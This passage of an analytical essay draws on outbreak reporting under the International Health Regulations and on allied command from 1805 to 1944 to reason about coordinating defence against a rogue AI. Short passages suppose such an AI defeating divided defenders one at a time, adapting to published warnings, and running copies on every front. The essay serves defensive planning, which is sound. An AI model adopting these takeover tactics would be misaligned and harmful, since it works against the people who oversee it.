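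The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. An official who saw such an incident would have known that the agreement applied. Until Washington and Beijing define an AI incident as clearly, an official with bad news can decide that it doesn't count as one. Even with a working phone line, one side may refuse to talk. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

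## Reporting disease outbreaks across borders

The United States and China have yet to define the AI incidents they promise to report to each other. For disease outbreaks, governments adopted new International Health Regulations in 2005 that specify which outbreaks a state must report, to whom and how fast. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers the rules, which bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

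### What a state must report

A state must notify WHO of any outbreak that its officials judge to meet at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading to other countries, and it carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, the state must report even a single case. The prospect of travel bans gives a government a motive to keep quiet, but under the fourth criterion it also counts toward the duty to report.

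A state has 24 hours to notify WHO after its officials assess an event, so a government that never hears about a cluster of deaths in a remote village isn't late. Under WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), WHO generally doesn't pass a notification on to all other governments until it has confirmed international spread, declared an emergency or met one of a few other conditions. Confidentiality reduces the harm a government may suffer from reporting, much as it does for members of an ISAC, but it can also delay the warning to everyone else.

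WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories and messages from doctors. PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that in an average month staff scan 60,000 pieces of information, find 1,000 relevant signals and identify 35 new events. When WHO asks a government about an unofficial report, the government must reply within 24 hours with whatever information it has.

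WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" if an extraordinary outbreak threatens other states and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected state and an expert committee, but the state has no veto. A declaration draws attention and money. WHO then issues recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice".

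WHO can't fine a state that stays silent about an outbreak or send inspectors without its permission. If a state refuses help, WHO can tell other governments what it knows. Its main means of pressure is therefore publicity, which works only if someone outside the government has already noticed signs of the outbreak.

### Four outbreaks

In the table, WHO's "main alarm" means its global alert for SARS, its emergency declarations for Ebola and COVID-19, and its labeling of Omicron as a "variant of concern".

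| | SARS | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 | Omicron variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known case | 16 November 2002 | December 2013 | Early December 2019 | 9 November 2021 |
| Experts recognise a new threat | Early January 2003 | March 2014 | 27 December 2019 | By 23 November 2021 |
| First official report to WHO or the public | 11 February 2003 | 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 | 24 November 2021 |
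| WHO's main alarm | 12 March 2003 | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 | 26 November 2021 |

The worst failure in the SARS outbreak was in sharing information. Health experts in Guangdong, China, were investigating an unusual pneumonia by early January 2003, but Chinese law treated such news as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. On 10 February, rumours reached WHO and ProMED, an online network for outbreak reports. China reported 305 cases the next day and said the outbreak was coming under control. Ten days later, a doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

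In April 2003 a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. China then dismissed its health minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339. Its failure to report the cases hadn't broken the international rules of the time, which covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Once governments knew what they faced, they isolated patients and traced their contacts effectively. WHO declared the outbreak contained in July, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. The outbreak led governments to adopt broader rules in 2005.

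China had reason to fear the economic effects of reporting SARS openly. According to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, its hotels lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, which cost the world economy an estimated $40 billion.

In the West African Ebola epidemic, the long delays were in noticing the outbreak and acting on it. In January 2014, officials investigated a cluster of deaths in the Guinean village where the first known patient, a small boy, had lived, and suspected cholera. A French laboratory identified Ebola in March, and the public announcement followed within about two days. On 31 March the charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak's geographic spread unprecedented, but a WHO spokesman played this down. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after counting about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The Associated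 Press later obtained internal documents in which WHO officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

COVID-19 involved failures both to share information and to act. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the new pneumonia within weeks, which was quick for a respiratory disease in winter. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals internal notices, which leaked. It issued a public statement the next day. WHO asked China for details on 1 January and got an official reply on 3 January, a day late. That same day, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome by early January, but it wasn't published until 11 January, by a Shanghai scientist's team acting without official approval. Chinese officials didn't confirm that the virus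 was spreading between people until 20 January.

WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 confirmed cases outside China. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's members later called February a "lost month", because many governments waited to see what would happen instead of preparing, even though they had been warned.

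South Africa reported the variant quickly and openly. Within about two weeks of the earliest known sample, scientists there and in Botswana had recognised that it had an alarming number of mutations. They shared its genetic data internationally, and South Africa told WHO on 24 November and the public on 25 November.

### The price of an honest report

Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa on the day South Africa publicly announced the Omicron variant, and many other countries followed. WHO had advised against such bans. According to *The End of the Beginning?*, the bans had severe economic consequences, especially for tourism, and southern African patients were often the last to get the vaccines that companies later adapted to Omicron. Other countries received an early warning and the genetic data they needed to develop those vaccines.

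The bans also failed to keep Omicron out. Dutch officials later found it in a sample taken on 19 November, before South Africa's report. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already dominant there, as the article *Omicron* notes. Critics feared that the bans would discourage other countries from reporting.

Travel bans can still slow an outbreak. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* estimates that Canada's five-month ban on flights from India in 2021 prevented 903 of 1,109 introductions of the Delta variant, or 81%, though the effect faded as Delta spread elsewhere. If cases double every three days, roughly as Omicron did in Britain, cutting introductions by 81% delays the epidemic by about a week. That week may help the country imposing the ban a lot, but much of the ban's harm falls on the country that gave the warning.

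Suppose a government expects that reporting a new variant would bring a loss of 10 from bans and outside help worth 2, for a net loss of 8. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that another country will find the variant and trace it back, in which case the silent government would lose 20 from bans and lost trust. The expected loss from silence is therefore 6, so the government stays silent, even if the warning would be worth 100 to the rest of the world.

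The government would reverse that decision if other countries paid it more than 2 for reporting, if they reduced the cost of their bans by more than 2, or if better monitoring elsewhere raised the chance of exposure above 40%. Each change would be cheap compared with a benefit of 100.

Many governments already pay farmers for animals they have to kill to stop an outbreak, so that reporting disease doesn't ruin them. No comparable fund covers a country's losses from travel bans. The closest precedent was a World Bank insurance scheme that paid poor countries about $196 million for COVID-19 in 2020. Its payments depended on how many people had died and how far the disease had spread, so it did little to reward early warning. A better scheme could pay as soon as an independent laboratory confirmed a report. Donors would still have to decide which losses the report had caused, and a country might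 exaggerate them.

The International Health Regulations already limit travel and trade bans. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026), a state may not restrict travel or trade more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. If it adds measures that significantly interfere with travel, it must inform WHO within 48 hours. But WHO can't make a state lift a ban, and a government that fears a new disease will usually worry more about its own voters than about a complaint from South Africa's government.

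Evidence from Africa suggests that governments respond to incentives when deciding whether to report outbreaks. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compares how 54 African countries reported meningitis to WHO before and after two policy changes. In 1988, after an outbreak during the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination, which was expensive for many pilgrims. The share of countries reporting any cases then fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. In 1996, an international group began supplying subsidised vaccines to countries that reported enough cases, and the share rose by about six percentage points a year relative to the same trend.

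The fall after 1988 was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the region with the most frequent epidemics. Countries outside it could more plausibly claim to have no cases. Reporting of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes, though the evidence for the fall is weaker when measles is used as a comparison. WHO standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, which may explain some of the rise. But Laxminarayan and colleagues expected better procedures to improve reporting most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

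### How long outbreaks go unreported

Delay is especially harmful when infections grow exponentially. In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) studied 347 outbreaks on WHO's public list. The median delay was 20 days before discovery, 32 days before public notice and 49 days before WHO itself published a report. If infections double every five days, one case becomes 16 after 20 days and about 84 after 32.

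The time to discovery fell by an average of 5.5% a year and the time to public notice by 2.5%. After the 2005 regulations took effect in June 2007, countries discovered outbreaks sooner than before, but the delay before public notice didn't change significantly. The regulations may explain little of the faster discovery, because when Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other dividing dates, the improvement was largest around June 2005, two years before the rules applied. SARS had already alarmed governments by then, and more people were getting online.

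The gap between discovery and public notice varied with the type of government. In the most democratic quarter of countries, the median was 17 days to discovery and 23 days to public notice. In the least democratic quarter, it was 10 days and about 32. This fits the idea that authoritarian governments delay announcing outbreaks, but the kinds of outbreak may also have differed, and Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across levels of democracy.

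Later studies cover different places and use different definitions, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Outbreaks studied | Median days from start to detection | Median days from detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| 22 fragile states, 2000–2010 | 29 | – |
| WHO's African region, 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| WHO's African region, 2019 | 4 | 4 |
| Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, 2018–2022 | 6 | 0 |
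| Thailand, 2024–2025 | 0 | 0 |

The first row comes from *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, which had detection dates for only 16 outbreaks. The figures for Africa come from *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*. They show that detection became faster while notification became slower. A health service that finds an outbreak sooner may know less about it and need longer to decide whether it is serious enough to report.

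The last two rows use the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify and seven more to complete the first response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 events in five countries and found that 27% met all three time limits. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't recognise or suspect the disease. More laboratory equipment or stricter reporting rules wouldn't have helped a nurse who mistook the first Lassa fever patient for a malaria case.

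Notification in this research means telling a country's own health authorities, which is much less risky than telling the world. Even so, in the Thai study, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, half of the 1,435 events met the full 7-1-7 target, but none of those in hotels did. Hotels may stay silent for commercial reasons, as a bank might when it hides a security breach, but delays in care or confusion about who should report could also explain the result.

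Detection has probably become faster since the 1990s, but these studies can't show whether governments have become more honest with each other. Bochner and colleagues let countries choose which events to review, and outbreaks that a government successfully concealed don't appear in any of the data.

### Ebola in 2026

The latest large test of the regulations began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where investigators responded to the deaths of four health workers within four days. On 15 May 2026 a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine, and the government declared an outbreak the same day. Uganda confirmed its first two cases on 15 and 16 May. On 17 May WHO declared an international emergency and thanked both governments for their "frankness", according to its *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). This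 was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee, as WHO (2026) noted three days later.

In 2014, WHO declared an emergency more than four months after the Ebola outbreak was announced. In 2026 it took two days, but the virus had already been spreading undetected for some time. When WHO declared the emergency, the Congolese province of Ituri already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people there, and miners moved in and out of the area.

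Both countries reported promptly, with very different results. Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), while the epidemic in Congo was still growing rapidly in August. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Uganda started with two known cases in its capital. Congo had hundreds of suspected cases in a war zone, and prompt reporting can't make up for late detection when responders can't safely reach patients.

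### The rules since 2024

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries, and the amended text now applies to 182 of the 196 parties. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which WHO considered and rejected for Ebola in 2026. They also strengthen some of the wording on sharing information. If a state refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now tell other countries what it knows, whereas the earlier wording was "may".

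These changes don't fix the basic weakness. A new committee will help states comply, but it can't punish them. The amendments give WHO no new powers, according to South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries.

The United States nevertheless rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, saying that they threatened its sovereignty. It had started the amendment process itself (Burci 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). Its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. American scientists can still send WHO information, but WHO has lost a major source of money and expertise, and other governments have seen a powerful state leave when it disliked the terms.

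A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, is meant to give countries something in return for sharing. WHO's members adopted it on 20 May 2025 but left its main terms to an annex. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. A dispute over access had already disrupted sharing in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford.

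Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and they missed their May 2026 target for adopting it. In September they still disagreed about what a state must do when it detects a pathogen and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). After two weeks of talks in November, a Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (News.at, 2026). The new target is May 2027, more than seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

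### An adversary that doesn't plan

Unlike a rogue AI, a virus has no commander and no plan. Viruses in different patients don't exchange information, and they don't time their spread to exploit a holiday or a dispute between governments. Natural selection can produce what looks like strategy by favouring variants that evade immunity, but it can't anticipate a countermeasure.

COVID-19 killed millions of people without having any of the unity that step 4 of the argument attributes to a rogue AI. Outbreaks therefore support steps 2 and 3, which are about the defenders being divided and the delays this causes, but they provide no evidence about how much an attacker gains from being united.

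Warnings about a virus should be easier to share than warnings about an intelligent enemy. Health officials can publish symptoms, test results and genetic sequences without helping the virus escape detection, yet governments still sometimes hide outbreaks. A rogue AI, by contrast, could read a public warning the day it appeared and change its methods before most defenders had acted on it.

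## Military coalitions against a single commander

An enemy general, unlike a virus, can plan to strike before his opponents have joined forces. In 1805 Austria, Russia and Britain planned to field about 400,000 men against Napoleon. He won with about half that number because he reached their armies before they had combined.

### Ulm and Austerlitz, 1805

In September an Austrian army of about 70,000 advanced into Bavaria and stopped around Ulm. Its Russian allies were still marching across Europe, and Austria had sent its largest army to northern Italy. Napoleon led about 200,000 men round behind Ulm and cut the Austrians off. On 20 October General Mack surrendered the city with about 25,000 men, and the French caught most of the others as they tried to escape. The nearest Russians, perhaps 40,000 men under Mikhail Kutuzov, were more than 200 kilometres to the east.

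Six weeks later, at Austerlitz in what is now the Czech Republic, Napoleon had about 73,000 men against about 85,000 Russians and Austrians. Delay would have helped the allies, because the Austrian army in Italy was on its way back and Prussia was preparing to join them. Kutuzov was in command and wanted to wait, but Tsar Alexander I was with the army and insisted on attacking. On 2 December the allies lost about 27,000 men, including prisoners, and the French about 9,000. Austria made peace before the end of the month, and Prussia came to terms with Napoleon.

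A model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War shows how much allies can lose by fighting separately. In the model, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets. Suppose 75,000 soldiers fight 100,000 of equal quality. If they meet all 100,000 at once, they lose, and the larger side has about 66,000 men left. If the 100,000 arrive as two armies of 50,000, one after the other, the 75,000 destroy both and still have 25,000 left.

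In the model, a united force can beat n equal armies in succession if it is larger than their combined total divided by √n. Against four armies, it needs just over half their total. A rogue AI with a twentieth of the defenders' resources could win only if they were split into more than 400 equal groups that it fought one at a time. Real battles follow the model only loosely, since it ignores terrain, supplies and morale, but it shows why allies who fight separately quickly lose the advantage of a small lead in numbers but not of a very large one.

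### A rule in place of a commander

By 1813 Napoleon had lost an army in Russia and raised another. Russia and Prussia fought him that spring at Lützen and Bautzen and lost both battles. At Bautzen the tsar again overruled his commander, Peter Wittgenstein, and sent the reserves to the wrong wing. Wittgenstein took a nap under a tree, according to *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany*. The two defeats convinced Russia and Prussia that they needed an unconventional strategy as well as closer cooperation (Leggiere 2015, *Trachenberg and Reichenbach*).

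An armistice in June gave the allies time to devise a plan and bring in Austria. When fighting resumed in August, the allies had about 512,000 men in their field armies and Napoleon had about 450,000, according to *Napoleon's Last Campaign in Germany*. The allies formed three main armies. Karl Philipp zu Schwarzenberg, an Austrian, led 220,000 men in Bohemia and nominally commanded all three armies. The Prussian general Gebhard von Blücher led 105,000 in Silesia. Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, a former French marshal who had become crown prince of Sweden, led 140,000 in north Germany.

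On 12 July, at Trachenberg in Silesia, Russia, Prussia and Sweden had agreed how these armies would work together. Several people later claimed credit for the idea, and *Austria, Prussia, and the Wars of Liberation, 1813–1814* (2014) emphasises the role of Schwarzenberg's chief of staff, Joseph Radetzky. The first version permitted the allies to fight Napoleon on favourable terms. The Austrians were less willing to risk this, and a week later they had the plan changed so that all three armies would avoid him, according to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*. An army that met Napoleon himself was to retreat while the other two advanced against his flanks, his supply lines and the marshals he had left in charge elsewhere.

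To follow this rule, a general mainly had to know where Napoleon was. He didn't need to wait for a council of war or for orders from Schwarzenberg. On 21 August Napoleon attacked Blücher, who retreated for several days. On 22 August Schwarzenberg crossed into Saxony and marched on Dresden, Napoleon's main supply base. Napoleon hurried back to defend it, leaving Marshal Macdonald to hold off Blücher. Blücher guessed that Napoleon had gone, turned round and beat Macdonald at the Katzbach river on 26 August.

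An army facing Napoleon had its own reasons to retreat, so that half of the rule was easy to keep. The other half required the two remaining armies to attack, and each could free ride by hanging back and leaving the attack to the other. The allies had partly guarded against this by mixing nationalities in every army. Bernadotte was reluctant to risk his Swedes, but he also had Prussian troops, who did most of the fighting at Großbeeren and Dennewitz and kept the French out of Berlin.

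The figures below come from *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany*.

| Battle in 1813 | French commander | French losses | Allied losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Großbeeren, 23 August | Oudinot | Over 3,000 | Over 1,000 (Prussians) |
| Katzbach, 26 August | Macdonald | 30,000, including the retreat | Under 1,000 on the day |
| Dresden, 26–27 August | Napoleon | 10,000 | 38,000 |
| Kulm, 29–30 August | Vandamme | 25,000 | 11,000 |
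| Dennewitz, 6 September | Ney | 21,500 | 9,700 (Prussians) |

The allies won all of these battles except Dresden, where they broke their own rule. The plan didn't cover what to do if Napoleon stayed on the defensive, and his brief pause in August tempted Schwarzenberg's army into a general offensive. The army had 215,000 men at Dresden against Napoleon's 135,000 and still lost. Austria, Prussia and Russia reaffirmed the plan on 9 September, according to History of War's *Treaty of Teplitz, 9 September 1813*.

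Napoleon had the unity of command that the allies lacked, but he used it badly. He told none of his subordinates his plans until just before the fighting resumed. When he finally asked for comments, Marshal Marmont warned that if he divided the army, he might win a great victory and learn the same day that he had lost two battles elsewhere. In September Napoleon told Ney to expect him on the road to Berlin, then changed his mind. The news never reached Ney, who marched to the meeting place and ran into the Prussians at Dennewitz. Napoleon also began the campaign believing that Austria could send at most 100,000 men against him from Bohemia. The allies had quietly moved much of the Silesian army there, and he had trouble finding this out because most Germans were hostile to him.

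The Trachenberg plan depended on there being only one Napoleon, with weaker marshals commanding his other armies. A rogue AI could put copies of the same model in charge on every front, so defenders might find no weaker commander to attack. They could still agree in advance, as the allies did, what each will do when another is attacked, so that they would not have to negotiate during the attack.

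### Leipzig and the campaign in France

In October Blücher pressed the allies to bring all their armies together. From 16 to 19 October, about 365,000 allied soldiers fought about 195,000 of Napoleon's at Leipzig. Napoleon lost about 70,000 men and the allies about 54,000. The Trachenberg plan had prescribed the opposite of such a battle, but History of War notes that the plan created the conditions for it by wearing Napoleon down.

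At Leipzig, Schwarzenberg still couldn't enforce his orders. He wanted to place Russian troops on marshy ground between two rivers, but the tsar told him that he could do as he liked with the Austrians and that the Russians would go elsewhere. This time the tsar was right, and the Austrians sent to the marshy ground made little progress. The tsar's power to overrule a commander therefore hurt the coalition at Austerlitz and Bautzen but helped it at Leipzig.

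The allies invaded France that winter and soon separated again. In February 1814 Schwarzenberg advanced along the Seine and Blücher along the Marne, where his roughly 50,000 men were strung out along the roads. Napoleon had about 30,000 men and beat them piece by piece in four battles between 10 and 14 February. Blücher lost at least 16,000 men and the French perhaps 3,500. Schwarzenberg should have been attacking hard, but he moved slowly, partly because the Austrian government wasn't sure it wanted to overthrow Napoleon. On 18 February Napoleon attacked him at Montereau and drove part of his army back.

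The allies had enough men to survive these defeats, and in March they promised each other not to make a separate peace. When Napoleon marched east to threaten their supply lines, they learned from captured letters that Paris was weakly defended. They left him behind and took the city on 31 March, and he abdicated the following week.

### Why the Allies waited until 1918 to appoint Foch

Britain and France began the First World War with no common commander. In August 1914 the British war minister, Lord Kitchener, told his field commander, Sir John French, that he would "in no case come in any sense under the orders of any Allied General". Britain had a small army that it couldn't quickly replace and an empire to defend, while the French commander, Joseph Joffre, believed he had authority over everyone. According to *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (Cappella Zielinski and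 Grauer, 2022), the argument over where the British would stand delayed the counter-attack on the Marne and gave the Germans more time to prepare. Sir John followed Joffre's plan during the battle and took back his independence afterwards.

The Allies tried closer arrangements in 1917 and early 1918. Britain placed its army under the French general Robert Nivelle for a single offensive, which failed with heavy casualties and gave British generals a strong argument against doing it again. In February 1918 an Allied committee led by Ferdinand Foch asked the national commanders for divisions to form a common reserve. Douglas Haig, the British commander, refused to give up any. He and the French commander, Philippe Pétain, relied instead on a promise to help each other. A common reserve would have protected both armies, but each commander could see that his divisions might be away helping the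 other when he needed them.

On 21 March about 70 German divisions attacked a stretch of front held by about 26 British divisions. Within days Pétain was preparing to fall back to protect Paris, while the British expected to fall back towards the Channel ports. Each retreat made sense for the army making it, but together they would have opened a gap for the Germans. On 26 March the British and French governments asked Foch to coordinate the Allied armies on the western front. On 3 April they gave him strategic direction of operations there, and the Americans joined the agreement.

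Foch could decide where and roughly when the armies should attack, and he could ask one army to send troops to another. He could not dismiss a national commander or control his tactics. Any commander who thought an order endangered his army could appeal to his own government. In August Haig refused to continue an attack near Amiens that he thought too costly, and Foch gave way. John Pershing, the American commander, had agreed in the spring emergency to lend divisions to the British and French, but only until he could gather them into an American army. When Foch proposed splitting up that army at the end of August, Pershing refused, and they settled on a smaller American attack followed by a larger one elsewhere.

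Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, credits the unified command with helping to end the war quickly. Foch's plan to attack along the whole front stopped the Germans from concentrating against one army at a time. But the number of American soldiers in France also rose from about 300,000 in March to nearly 2 million in November, and the Germans suffered nearly a million casualties in their own offensives that spring and summer. The Allies would probably have won in the end without Foch if they got through the spring.

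### Eisenhower's headquarters in 1944

Britain and the United States appointed Dwight Eisenhower as common commander for the invasion of Normandy months in advance. He took his orders from the Combined Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the two countries' most senior officers. The governments therefore continued to bargain over strategy above his headquarters rather than within it.

On 6 June 1944 the Allies landed about 156,000 soldiers in Normandy under Eisenhower's command. His deputy, Arthur Tedder, was British, and so were the first commanders of his land, sea and air forces. His chief of staff was American. British and American officers worked together in each section of the staff, usually with a head from one country and a deputy from the other. A British planner could therefore find out what the Americans intended by asking a colleague, without sending a formal request to another army.

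The heavy bombers were the hardest forces for Eisenhower to bring under his control. Arthur Harris, who led the British bomber force, wanted to keep bombing German cities, and his American counterpart, Carl Spaatz, preferred to bomb oil plants. Eisenhower wanted both forces to destroy the railways that would carry German reinforcements to the beaches, and he was ready to resign over it. In April he got "direction" of the bombers, a word the British preferred to "command", but he kept it only until September. Churchill feared that the railway bombing would kill too many French civilians and appealed to Roosevelt, who declined to limit it.

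National commanders kept a right of appeal, as they had under Foch, but Eisenhower made it harder to use. Before the landings in North Africa in 1942, the British proposed to let their army commander appeal against any order he thought would endanger his troops. Eisenhower objected, and the revised instructions let the commander appeal only in a grave and exceptional situation. He also had to tell Eisenhower first and explain his reasons.

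Governments could also put pressure on Eisenhower directly. In January 1945 he planned to abandon Strasbourg to shorten his line during a German attack. Charles de Gaulle, who led the French government, ordered French troops to defend the city anyway, and Eisenhower changed the plan. Ownership of equipment could also affect decisions. Morey writes that when Churchill wanted to invade the Balkans, Eisenhower's refusal to release landing craft did much to end the debate, and that it "certainly did not hurt" that the Americans owned them.

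### Divided command on the German side

Hitler could overrule every German officer, but nobody below him commanded the whole defence of France. Gerd von Rundstedt was the senior general in the west, but Erwin Rommel, who led the army group on the Channel coast, could take their disagreements straight to Hitler. The air force and navy answered to their own chiefs.

The generals disagreed about where to place their ten armoured and mechanised divisions. Rommel wanted them close to the beaches because he expected Allied aircraft to destroy them on the roads. Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, who was responsible for the armoured forces, wanted to hold them inland for one large counter-attack. Hitler gave three to Rommel and three to the army group in southern France, and kept four under his own headquarters. This left too few divisions for either plan to work. Hitler made this decision alone, but it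 was much like the compromises that critics of coalitions often complain about, in which a committee chooses the option that offends the fewest members.

Early on 6 June Rundstedt asked for two of the four reserve divisions. Hitler's headquarters would not release them without his approval, and he was asleep. He approved it that afternoon. Only one armoured division made a serious counter-attack on the first day. The response was slow partly because of the divided command, but also because Rommel was at home in Germany, Allied aircraft would have made any daytime march dangerous, and a deception had led the Germans to expect a larger landing near Calais. Still, Eisenhower could commit his reserves faster than Rundstedt could, even though he answered to two governments rather than to one man.

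Copies of an AI could create the same bottleneck if they had to refer every important decision to one copy. They could avoid it by letting each copy act for itself, but then they would rely on unity of effort, as the Allied armies did in 1813.

### Coalitions and single states compared

People tend to remember dramatic wars, so famous wars are poor evidence about coalitions in general. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer compiled data on 492 major battles in 62 wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Of the 984 sides in these battles, 228 were coalitions whose members fought together on the same battlefield. Coalitions won almost 54% of their battles, and forces fighting alone won 45%. If every result were independent, the true difference would probably be between about 2 and 16 percentage points. Battles in the same war often involve the same armies, so the real uncertainty is greater.

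The advantage comes largely from the United States. Without the battles involving US forces, coalitions and lone forces did about equally well. Coalitions without US forces supplied on average only about half of the troops in their battles, so they had little numerical advantage to offset any friction between partners. Their similar results suggest that this friction was modest, which counts against the idea that division usually severely weakens the larger side. However, the lone forces they fought were ordinary armies with their own rivalries and misunderstandings.

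Experience fighting together mattered more than coalition membership itself. Coalitions in which at least two partners had fought together before won nearly 60% of their battles, while the others won 40%. Fighting together may help partners learn each other's methods and settle who commands whom. But a state may also avoid fighting again beside a partner that let it down, and a coalition that loses its first battle may not fight again. In either case, the experienced group would contain better coalitions even if practice had no effect.

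*Better Together or Alone* (2018), a presentation that covers 130 battles of the two world wars, found that democracies won 65% of battles alone and 64% in coalition. Other states won 30% alone and 50% in coalition, but that comparison includes only 18 coalitions, and the margin of error for the difference just reaches zero. Coalitions of more than two states had less favourable casualty ratios than pairs.

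Morey studied whole wars to see whether a coalition's command structure affected its chance of winning. He compared 188 warring sides since 1816 with a statistical model that accounted for who started the war, the balance of power, and the number of states and democracies on each side.

| Command structure | Example | Predicted chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 21% |
| Shared plan, separate national commanders | Arab states in 1948 | 33% |
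| Committee or shared command | Gulf War, 1991 | 49% |
| One commander | Western Allies, 1944 | 63% |

The trend is clear, and the difference between fighting without a coalition and having one commander is statistically significant, but no single step from one row to the next is. *Centralized command and coalition victory* (Morey 2020), a later version of the study, also found that the odds of victory rise as members give up more control.

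Studies differ on whether more partners help. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015), in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, found that states in larger coalitions were more likely to win wars and disputes between 1816 and 2000. In Morey's model, each additional non-democratic member cuts the odds of victory by about 37%, while each additional democracy raises them by about 38%. Morey holds power constant, so these figures exclude the effect of the power a new member brings. The two results are therefore compatible if partners help mainly by adding power. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) argues that free riding and competition keep a coalition's power from equalling the sum of its members' power.

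All these comparisons share a selection problem because states choose when to form coalitions. Many join a war when they expect their side to win, which makes coalitions look more effective than they are. Others, like Napoleon's enemies, band together because an enemy is unusually dangerous, which biases the comparison the other way.

Another problem with Morey's comparison is that he classifies most coalitions by the most integrated command they ever had. The western Allies of the First World War count as having one commander, although they fought for more than three and a half years without one. A coalition that collapses early has no time to unify, so it counts as not unified. Suppose command structure has no effect, and 40 of 100 coalitions lose quickly. Of the 60 that survive, 40 eventually win, and half of the eventual winners and half of the eventual losers appoint a single commander.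 The unified group will have won 20 of 30 wars, or 67%, and the rest only 20 of 70, or 29%. Coalitions that win quickly also have no time to unify, which would reduce this false effect.

Recording when each change of command happened would help solve the problem. Mahoney's *How Friends Fight* (2023) uses a data set that he built to track each coalition's command arrangements on each front, day by day, from 1900 to 2003. The data suggest that formal command institutions improve strategy when the partners have similar bargaining power and can hamper it when one partner dominates. A dominant partner may be able to get its way without formal institutions, as the United States could when it owned the landing craft.

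## False and planted reports in shared channels

Most of the failures described so far involved true information that reached too few people. In June 1944, by contrast, false reports reached the German high command quickly, and it believed them.

False reports are harder to keep out of a channel with many members than one with few. Suppose each member of a sharing centre has an independent 0.1% chance per month that an intruder will take over its account and use it to plant false reports. The chance of this happening to at least one member in a given month is about 1% with ten members and 39% with 500. Analysts at the larger centre also know each member less well. If members' security systems automatically block every address the centre lists, a planted report can take effect before anyone reads it.

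False reports can be mistakes or lies. An analyst may mistake a harmless server for a malicious one, or a careless member may forward thousands of unchecked alerts, some of them correct. A liar is harder to deal with because he can study the checks and write a report that passes them.

### The false army of 1944

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's security service, caught or recruited German spies and used some of them to send false reports to German intelligence. By 1944 it controlled almost the whole German network in Britain. The most successful agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He and his MI5 case officer invented more than twenty informants, and Germany paid their expenses.

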